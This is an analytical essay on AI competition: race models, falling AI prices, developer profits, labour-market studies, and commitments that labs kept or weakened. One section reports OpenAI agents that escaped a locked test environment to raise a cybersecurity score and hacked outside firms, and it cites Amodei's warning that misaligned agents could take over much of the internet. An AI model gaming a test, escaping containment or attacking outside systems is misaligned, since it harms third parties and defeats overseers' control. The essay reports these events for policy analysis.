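Amodei's standard for success is whether the overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. The simple race can illustrate what this depends on. Suppose that two ordinary firms are racing and a careful third firm joins, which always keeps its speed at 0.2:

| Race | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary firms | 33% |
| Careful third firm joins | 34% |
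| Ordinary third firm joins | 40% |
| Careful third firm joins, and buyers start rewarding safety at all three | 26% |

The careful firm wins about one race in five and is safer when it does. But the other two firms respond to the extra competition by raising their speed from 0.33 to 0.38, which cancels out the benefit. Adding the careful firm is therefore much better than adding an ordinary one, but slightly worse than adding no third firm.

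If Anthropic's founders, staff and investors would otherwise have built an ordinary AI company, its existence probably helps even without a race to the top. If they would have stayed out of AI, Anthropic has to influence its rivals enough to make up for the competition it adds. In the last row, the newcomer's example leads buyers everywhere to reward safety, and the risk falls below its original level even though there are now three firms.

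These numbers leave out the effect on timing, which Amodei admits is a real problem. He thinks the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic's February report describes how this happens. Rivals can train their models on Claude's outputs, which breaks Anthropic's terms of service, or study its models to work out its methods. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry, and its orders for computing power encourage suppliers to build more.

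Anthropic argues that acceleration could also reduce risk, by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian countries or by bringing advanced AI while developers still use today's relatively safe training methods. It says the overall effect isn't obvious. That may be right, but it leaves a large gap in the company's risk assessment, because Anthropic treats acceleration as a meaningful caveat to its conclusion that the risks are low.

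Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade. Anthropic's lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". If the best available methods can't control a much more capable AI, getting every company to adopt them won't be enough. He and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes that careful companies can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

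The two also disagree about how much a company needs to lead. Amodei accepts that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is behind. Calvin criticised Anthropic for a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. A careful company may be better placed as a close second if it would have nearly as much influence there, speed up the field less and still attract enough customers and investors.

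Anthropic has some influence that doesn't depend on rivals copying it, because it publishes evidence about dangerous capabilities and advises governments. It thinks people take it more seriously because it builds some of the best models. It supported SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI that became law. This kind of influence may be the most robust part of the case, since a law applies even to companies that aren't swayed by their recruits' opinions.

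### A theorem against socially minded developers

The economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan whose models of AI races appeared earlier) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (2025), even though his assumptions are quite generous to socially minded developers. He assumes that the risks of AGI are real, that safe AGI products are possible, and that some funders are willing to pay for them even if this doesn't maximise profit. He also assumes that other firms care only about profit and can release unrestricted products that may cause harm.

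Gans reasons backwards from the point at which both kinds of product are on the market. The socially minded developer could limit the use of unrestricted AGI by competing for its users, but Gans shows that this would be prohibitively expensive. The socially minded developer therefore doesn't preempt the for-profit firms. They develop AGI, and it can't minimise the harm from their products.

An example, separate from Gans's own model, shows why this could be so expensive. Suppose an unrestricted AI is worth $10 per task to its users and a safe one is worth only $7, because it refuses some requests. Each costs $1 per task to run. A for-profit firm can cut its price almost to $1, which leaves users $9 better off. To match that, the safe developer would have to pay users $2 per task and cover the $1 running cost, losing $3 each time. At 10 billion tasks a year, it would lose $30 billion. For-profit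 firms can predict that the funders won't keep paying this, so the threat of competition doesn't deter them.

An earlier working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, concluded more strongly that a socially minded developer has "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise the use of unrestricted products and cannot preempt for-profit firms. In the published version, the developer could limit their use, but at a prohibitive cost, so the result depends more on how much money the developer has and how much users prefer the unrestricted product.

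A defender of commercial safety could deny that users prefer the less safe AI. If customers would pay more for the safe AI because it is more reliable, its developer could win them over and still make a profit. This seems realistic for a bank or hospital, but not for someone who wants to write malware, and customers of that kind may account for much of the harm.

Amodei would more likely reject the idea that a careful developer can restrain others only by beating them in the market. In his account, such a developer also changes what the others release, by giving them better techniques and leading employees, customers and governments to expect more of them. That is a reasonable objection to applying the theorem to Anthropic. But the race to the top would have to reach every developer able to build AGI, since a single firm that ignored it could still release the unrestricted product.

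## Who has gained from AI so far

We can't observe an economy with AGI yet, but companies have sold weaker AI for several years. If competition spreads the benefits, prices should be falling quickly, developers should be struggling to make large profits, and users should be getting much more value than they pay for. If owners keep the benefits, profits and share prices should be rising while people in exposed jobs (those whose tasks AI can largely do) lose pay or work. All of these can happen at once.

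### Prices

The research organisation Epoch AI measured the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

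The cost of a given level of AI capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline in *The Price of Intelligence*, which compares models' list prices with their estimated capability. The quality-adjusted price per token (a short piece of text) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly over the same period, so the whole decline came from newer models being better. The adjusted price didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

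These estimates differ largely because they describe different customers. Suppose the best model costs $10 per task this year. Next year a better one also costs $10, and a small new model matches the old one for 80 cents. Someone who only needs this year's capability saves 92%, while someone who always buys the best model saves nothing. Epoch AI measured the saving for the first kind of customer. Zhu's index covers models at every level of quality, including many that aren't the cheapest at their level. Zhu also couldn't establish a fall in the price per completed task, but this isn't much evidence against Epoch AI's result, because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses and data on few of the cheapest models.

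The best models have become a little cheaper per token. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI was charging $10 and $50 for its rival model, GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini 2026) describes the cut as part of a price war in which professionals seem quick to switch to a cheaper model if it performs well enough.

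The price per token can be misleading, though, because the best models use a lot of tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that harder tasks often require more steps, and a developer can't spread the cost of those steps over more users as it can with training. The costs below come from an independent testing company, in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). They show what each model costs, on average, for one task in the company's Intelligence Index:

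| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 | $26.54 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember (Meta) | 36 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 33 | $0.60 |

Fable 5.2 costs about 190 times as much per task as Muse Ember. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, then in about two years Fable's current performance will cost what Ember's costs now. Most people would then get today's best AI cheaply, but businesses that could pay more would already have something better.

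The open-weight model in this table isn't the cheapest. In September, on an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task, while two closed models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Claude Opus 5, both scored 61 at $0.55 and $1.23 respectively. So closed developers are undercutting one another, and customers don't depend entirely on open models for low prices.

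Open models may also be further behind than they seemed. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its tests and based most of its index on private questions or answers. For the same models, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12, even counting as open a model whose weights weren't available yet. The wider gap suggests that open models put less pressure on the price of the best AI than the old scores implied.

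Falling prices alone don't prove that competition is working. Better chips and methods would lower a monopolist's costs too, and investors may be subsidizing part of the discount. The economist Nils Lehr, who co-wrote the pricing model described earlier, raised the point about investors in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. He expected the curve to be much flatter if it included the companies' losses.

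OpenAI spent about 2.6 times its revenue in 2025, so prices about 2.6 times as high would have covered all its spending if no customers had left. That is a big subsidy, but prices falling 13-fold a year drop by that factor in less than five months. Losses can explain why prices are low at a particular time, but they would have to keep growing very quickly to explain most of the decline.

If the price of AGI fell this fast, it would help buyers and hurt anyone selling the same work. If an AI that could do someone's job first cost $1,000 an hour, a 13-fold annual decline would bring its price below $15 in about 20 months, and an employer would then pay a person no more than that for the same job. People on both sides of the argument about distribution can therefore cite the same price data.

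### Profits

Developers have so far kept little of AI's value as profit. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar of sales, according to figures from its amended filing cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026).

Anthropic's recent results look better. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Companies' adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares. Anthropic also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Its margin is far below what a monopolist could earn in the earlier pricing examples. But, as in Amodei's example, heavy spending on future models may hide a good profit on existing ones.

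OpenAI has been losing much more money than Anthropic, while chip makers are doing far better than either. Nvidia reported a net profit of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, or 56 cents for every dollar of sales. This is what economists would expect if chips were the scarce input. Cloud companies are in between, because they have to buy the chips before they can rent them to developers. They have some protection if AI falls short of expectations, since developers can't cancel many of their contracts, but the contracts offer little protection if the developers run out of money.

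Owners can also gain when their shares rise in value, even if the company makes no profit. On paper, OpenAI's shareholders gained roughly $400 billion between its funding rounds of February and November 2026, while the company was spending more than it earned. The rise in Anthropic's shares produced an accounting loss of about $80 billion. Mowshowitz explains that the company had to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares, so the noteholders gained what the company recorded as a loss.

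A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so adding this gain to the profits when they arrive would count the same money twice. The gain is more useful as a forecast of those profits. If investors want a return of 8% a year and expect no further growth, a company worth $1.25 trillion, as OpenAI was in November, has to earn about $100 billion a year. Investors are therefore betting that competition won't push developers' profits close to zero. They could be wrong, as investors in telephone and internet companies were around 2000. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that the networks built in that boom stayed useful after many of their owners had failed, so the public can benefit from an investment even when investors lose their money. But AI chips wear out or become obsolete much faster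 than fibre-optic cable.

Far fewer people share in these gains than use AI. Many Americans own no shares, as Trammell and Patel's figures showed, and most people couldn't buy Anthropic's until it listed in November. OpenAI's nonprofit is an unusual shareholder because it is supposed to spend its gains on charity. For everyone else, the main ways to benefit were to work for a developer, invest in one privately, or own shares in a company that had invested.

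### Pay and hiring

AI helps people do some kinds of work faster. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, which Marciniak summarises, 453 college-educated professionals did writing tasks, some with ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised the assessed quality of the work by 18%. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at one company and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more issues an hour. Less experienced agents improved most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and in some cases did slightly worse work.

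We can't tell from either result who received the money. If the agents' hourly pay stayed the same, the labour cost of each resolved issue fell by 13%. Their employer could have kept that saving, cut its prices, raised wages or hired fewer agents. Babina and colleagues, whom Marciniak also cites, found that US firms that invested more in AI increased their sales and employment, but that larger firms received most of the gains. Some of those new jobs may have replaced jobs at smaller competitors.

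Clients can stop hiring freelancers much faster than employers can change their staff. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost both work and income after the release of ChatGPT and of image generators such as Midjourney. The losses after ChatGPT's release were modest, at about 2% fewer jobs and 5% lower monthly earnings. A good track record didn't protect freelancers, and some of the top ones lost more than others.

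Studies of ordinary employees have found conflicting results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones after companies began to adopt generative AI. This estimate accounts for shocks that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. Older workers in the same occupations didn't see a similar fall, and pay changed much less than employment.

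*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that using AI chatbots had no significant effect on workers' earnings or hours in Denmark. The study linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and its estimates were precise enough to exclude average effects larger than 1%. The workers said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time.

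The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly measured what happened to people who had jobs, so a person who was never hired doesn't appear in their results as a worker with lower pay. The US decline could also have little effect on an average across all ages. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 13% fall in their employment reduces its total employment by only about 1%. The studies also cover different countries and periods, and the Danish data end in 2024.

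It is still unclear how much of the US decline AI caused. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose, which may have hurt young programmers in particular. The comparison within firms only partly solves this problem, because a firm could cut junior programming jobs for reasons that don't apply to its other staff. Both studies also used data from before the more capable AI agents of 2026, so they could easily understate the current effects.

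### Access and value to users

AI has spread quickly, at least in rich countries. Nearly 40% of US adults under 65 used it by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had (Fruits and Stout, 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*). People also use it more often. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use had more than doubled.

To estimate what this is worth to users, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked representative samples of about 1,500 Americans in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person received one randomly chosen offer between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted at each price, the economists estimated how much compensation users would need, and then calculated

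consumer surplus = average compensation per month × number of users × 12

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median compensation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total value had reached $183 billion by July 2026. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase came from more people using AI.

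Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their totals with global consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion in 2025. On those figures, users received at least 89% of the combined value in 2025, which fits Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep very little. The revenue figure is weak because it comes from a July 2025 forecast by the research company Gartner, and OpenAI alone took in $13 billion that year from consumers and businesses together. Even if the true figure were three times as high, users would have received almost three-quarters of the value.

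The gap between the average and the median is a larger problem for claims about broad benefits. If all 115 million users valued AI at the median of $11.48 a month, the annual total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. A minority of people who value AI highly therefore account for most of the surplus. The estimate may be too low for them, since 12% of respondents refused $500 and the calculation doesn't count value above that amount.

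The survey could also overstate what society gains. The offers were hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on AI. More importantly, some people may value AI because their colleagues or competitors have it. A job applicant might want $200 to write applications without AI if other applicants still have it, but much less if they give it up too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they didn't measure these effects on other people, or the gains to producers.

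Americans who aren't well off also seem to benefit from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that income was only weakly related to how much people valued AI, and that a college degree made no significant difference. About three-quarters of users had no paid subscription. How often someone used AI mattered most, and using it at work also raised its value. Free users may still get less access than paying users, because companies are unlikely to give away many tasks that cost $26.54 each.

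Differences between countries are much larger. Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* found that people in Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as the country's working-age population would suggest. In India the figure was 0.27 times. We would expect this if people need good internet access and office jobs to get much out of AI, but Claude is only one product, and cheaper or free rivals may be more popular in poorer countries.

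Businesses have also adopted AI faster than they have profited from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39% reported any effect on its operating profit. Most of those put the effect at less than 5% of profit. Many companies may not have reorganised their work around AI yet, or AI may not be very useful to them. Competition could also hold profits down even if AI worked well, because companies that all save the same amount may cut their prices instead of raising their profits. The survey results are consistent with all three explanations.

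### Which forecasts fit the record

People who expect competition to spread the benefits have been right about the market for AI itself. Several companies sell similar models, older capabilities become cheap within months, and users seem to get far more value than they pay for. It is too early to say whether developers will end up with almost no profit, because they are still spending so much on the next model that nobody knows what a mature AI business would earn. Investors, however, expect it to earn a lot.

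People who expect owners to keep the benefits have been right that shareholders and chip makers would gain a great deal, but these gains don't yet show that capital is replacing labour. Part of Nvidia's profit is probably rent, which could shrink if competitors make enough good chips, and the rise in developers' share prices depends on profits that may never arrive. The fall in hiring of young Americans is better evidence that owners will keep the benefits, although it has so far affected a small group and the Danish results suggest otherwise.

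The central disagreement is about what happens when AI can do most work, which data from 2025 and 2026 can't show. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that people were using generative AI for 1% to 7% of their working hours. Even if AI made them 50% faster during 7% of their hours, it would save only about 2% of all working time. An effect that small is hard to detect in a country's labour share, which changes for many other reasons. Restrepo's more hopeful prediction, that total wages will stay above their level before AGI, is just as untested.

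No one has been able to test whether cheap AI would make up for lost wages, because few people have lost much pay to AI. At today's values, it would make up for very little. The average user's surplus is about $1,500 a year, which a 3% pay cut would cancel for someone who earns $50,000. The median user's surplus is about $138, which a 0.3% cut would cancel at the same salary.

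## What developers did when caution was costly

If competition makes developers careless, they should drop precautions that hurt their business, whereas if commercial success pays for safety, a successful developer should be able to keep them. Distinguishing between these predictions requires cases in which a company stood to lose revenue, time or its lead over rivals, and outsiders can see whether it accepted the loss. A safety test that delays nothing, or a speech about extinction, is consistent with both predictions.

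Releases that a government held back don't show whether developers choose caution when it is costly, because the developers didn't make the choice. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. It is harder to rule out delays that would have happened anyway because a product wasn't ready or chips were short, since usually only the company knows its original schedule.

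### Sales and releases that developers gave up

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. It gave up general sales of its best model when rivals were only months behind.

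Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, so some suspicion was natural. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. So Anthropic didn't invent the danger, but it postponed the revenue for only about two months. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

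Anthropic's refusal of some military work cost it more and has lasted longer. The company would not agree to let the US government use Claude for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Department of War also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". In August a federal district court largely sided with the company and ruled that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company has warned investors that, however the case ends, the dispute could hurt its reputation and lead customers to delay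 purchases.

Anthropic kept this policy under more pressure than any competitor could have applied. But the case is better evidence about who controls AI than about how carefully companies build it. The government argues that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto legal uses, and people who distrust AI executives may have some sympathy with that. The refusal also didn't prevent Anthropic from completing a record share sale nine months later.

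OpenAI has slowed down too, mostly after something went wrong. In July 2026 it revealed that its AI agents, trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a pause in parts of its frontier development. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap, in early September, so the pause can't have delayed its main product for long.

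Later that month, Altman said OpenAI would delay listing its shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company that can raise money privately gives up much less by delaying a listing than one that can't.

### Commitments that developers weakened

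In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team working on this broke up in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

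OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing capacity it had in 2023, so the pledge would have taken a smaller share of the total as capacity grew. If capacity grew fourfold, that share would fall to 5%. OpenAI was apparently unwilling to spare even that much when its products needed the same chips.

Testing time has also shrunk. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones, as it tried to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That could be true, but automated tests mostly check for dangers that people have already anticipated. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes safety results, about three weeks later. The company called the first version experimental,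 although the public could already use it.

The motives in these cases are debatable, but there is much less doubt about why companies changed two written safety policies, because they themselves gave competition as a reason.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, in April 2025. The new version allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but the provision still gives the least careful developer some influence over OpenAI's standards, which is the mechanism that drives a race to the bottom.

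Anthropic made a similar change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It dropped its promise, made in the original 2023 version, to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. According to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors raced ahead.

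Anthropic argues that if the careful companies stop, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. This argument is reasonable and may be correct, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise. Anthropic also began publishing regular risk reports under the new policy, so it became more open about the danger while keeping more freedom to continue.

The least certain case may be the most serious. Basu summarises a New York Times report from September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI ignored the kind of warning that a careful company would seek out. Basu's summary doesn't make clear what the warnings recommended or how much following them would have cost.

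### The proposal to pace the frontier

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. It is milder than the pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for in 2023. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter asking all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but no lab stopped.

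In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which Altman said OpenAI had helped to word. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress, and said that no single lab could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

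In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a plan that same month. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He thought equally misaligned but more capable agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

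Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. Current models do show what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two, if developers used it for alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
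2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to accepting embedded evaluators, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Evaluators make the company easier to check but don't slow it down, and every measure that would limit speed depended on others. Mowshowitz also read Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators, but that anything more had to apply across the industry.

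Altman replied within days, in a message that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*. He agreed about pacing, called the evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. At a conference in November, he said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted", according to NPR. Both chief executives have publicly said that the race is too fast, and both are still racing. Models of racing firms predict this, so the executives' agreement is weak evidence that either will slow down.

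On September 29, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they endorsed internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a dedicated team to run those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The companies had already adopted several of these practices. Trump described the one-page accord as "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Because the accord required little change from the companies, their signing it is weak evidence that they would accept limits that lost them capital or customers.

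### What Anthropic then did alone

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, and that it wouldn't bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later he announced some measures that take extra time.

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, among them some of the most senior people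 in charge of capabilities work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after it finishes training a frontier-advancing model before using that model in research aimed at improving later ones.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, it is giving up half its lead. The day before his announcement, Google DeepMind had credited Gemini's latest advance to AI's ability to improve itself, so at least one rival wasn't waiting.

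Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public delay would be a huge risk because someone would expose it. Embedded evaluators might be able to settle such questions, which is a good reason to want them even though they don't slow anything down.

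The measures can be expensive for Anthropic and still do little for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much each would delay powerful AI. The figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and those for waiting periods assume that developers keep them up throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development:

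| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so pretraining that starts in January can use what the company has learned since November.

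A simple example shows why a waiting period also costs less than its length. Suppose that the previous model lets a company do research 1.6 times as fast as it could without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast. For 14 days the company works at 1.6 instead of 2, so it falls behind by

14 × (1 − 1.6/2) = 2.8 days

Five generations with similar improvements would add up to two weeks. A longer wait costs proportionally more, and a bigger jump between models makes any wait more effective.

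The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) was much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, the right response was to stop the car, but Amodei's September proposal amounted to slowing to 50 km/h, and the November details to slowing to 85. Lifland also wants a pause, but calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and useful practice for a longer one.

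Amodei recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, but Anthropic, acting alone, adopted one of 14 days, which is 16% to 23% as long. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the gap as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors. The gap may be the closest thing available to a measurement of how competition affects caution. Part of it could have another explanation, since Amodei called the shorter period an experiment and said it might grow.

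The company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below their offer price the week before. One morning's trading can't isolate the effect of the essay, but it doesn't support the fear that investors will punish any delay.

### How much caution survived

Competition seems to have limited, but not eliminated, developers' willingness to make sacrifices for caution. Anthropic accepted losses that it could estimate and survive, such as two months of general sales, one very large customer and six weeks of pretraining. But it withdrew its promise to stop training for as long as its safeguards fell short, a promise that could have made it lose the race. OpenAI similarly reserved the right to respond if a rival lowered its standards. People who expect competition to override caution can point to these policy changes, while those who think commercial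 success helps can reply that a weaker company might not have been able to refuse the Pentagon or move 100 engineers to safety work.

There are too few clear cases to conclude much more. Nearly all the examples of costly restraint come from Anthropic, in a year when it was at or near the front and had plenty of money. Nobody knows how it would behave if it fell well behind, and in the race experiment described earlier, players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left with no choice by circumstances.

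The public record probably also makes developers look more careful than they are. A company that delays a model for safety reasons has an incentive to announce it, but when a company skips a test or ignores a warning, outsiders usually find out only if an employee talks to a journalist or something goes wrong.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Developers say they would slow down if others did. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". The obvious solution is for developers to agree to slow down together, but US competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

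Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how a joint pause could violate US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. A court could easily put a joint pause in this category, because it is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

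The danger depends on how the companies design the pause:

| Arrangement | Legal risk under Section 1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test still halts another's work |
| Companies sign a formal agreement to pause together | High | A court may find it illegal per se |
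| A law requires every company to stop at set thresholds | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

A pause is more likely to work if companies commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish anyone who cheats. But these same steps would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

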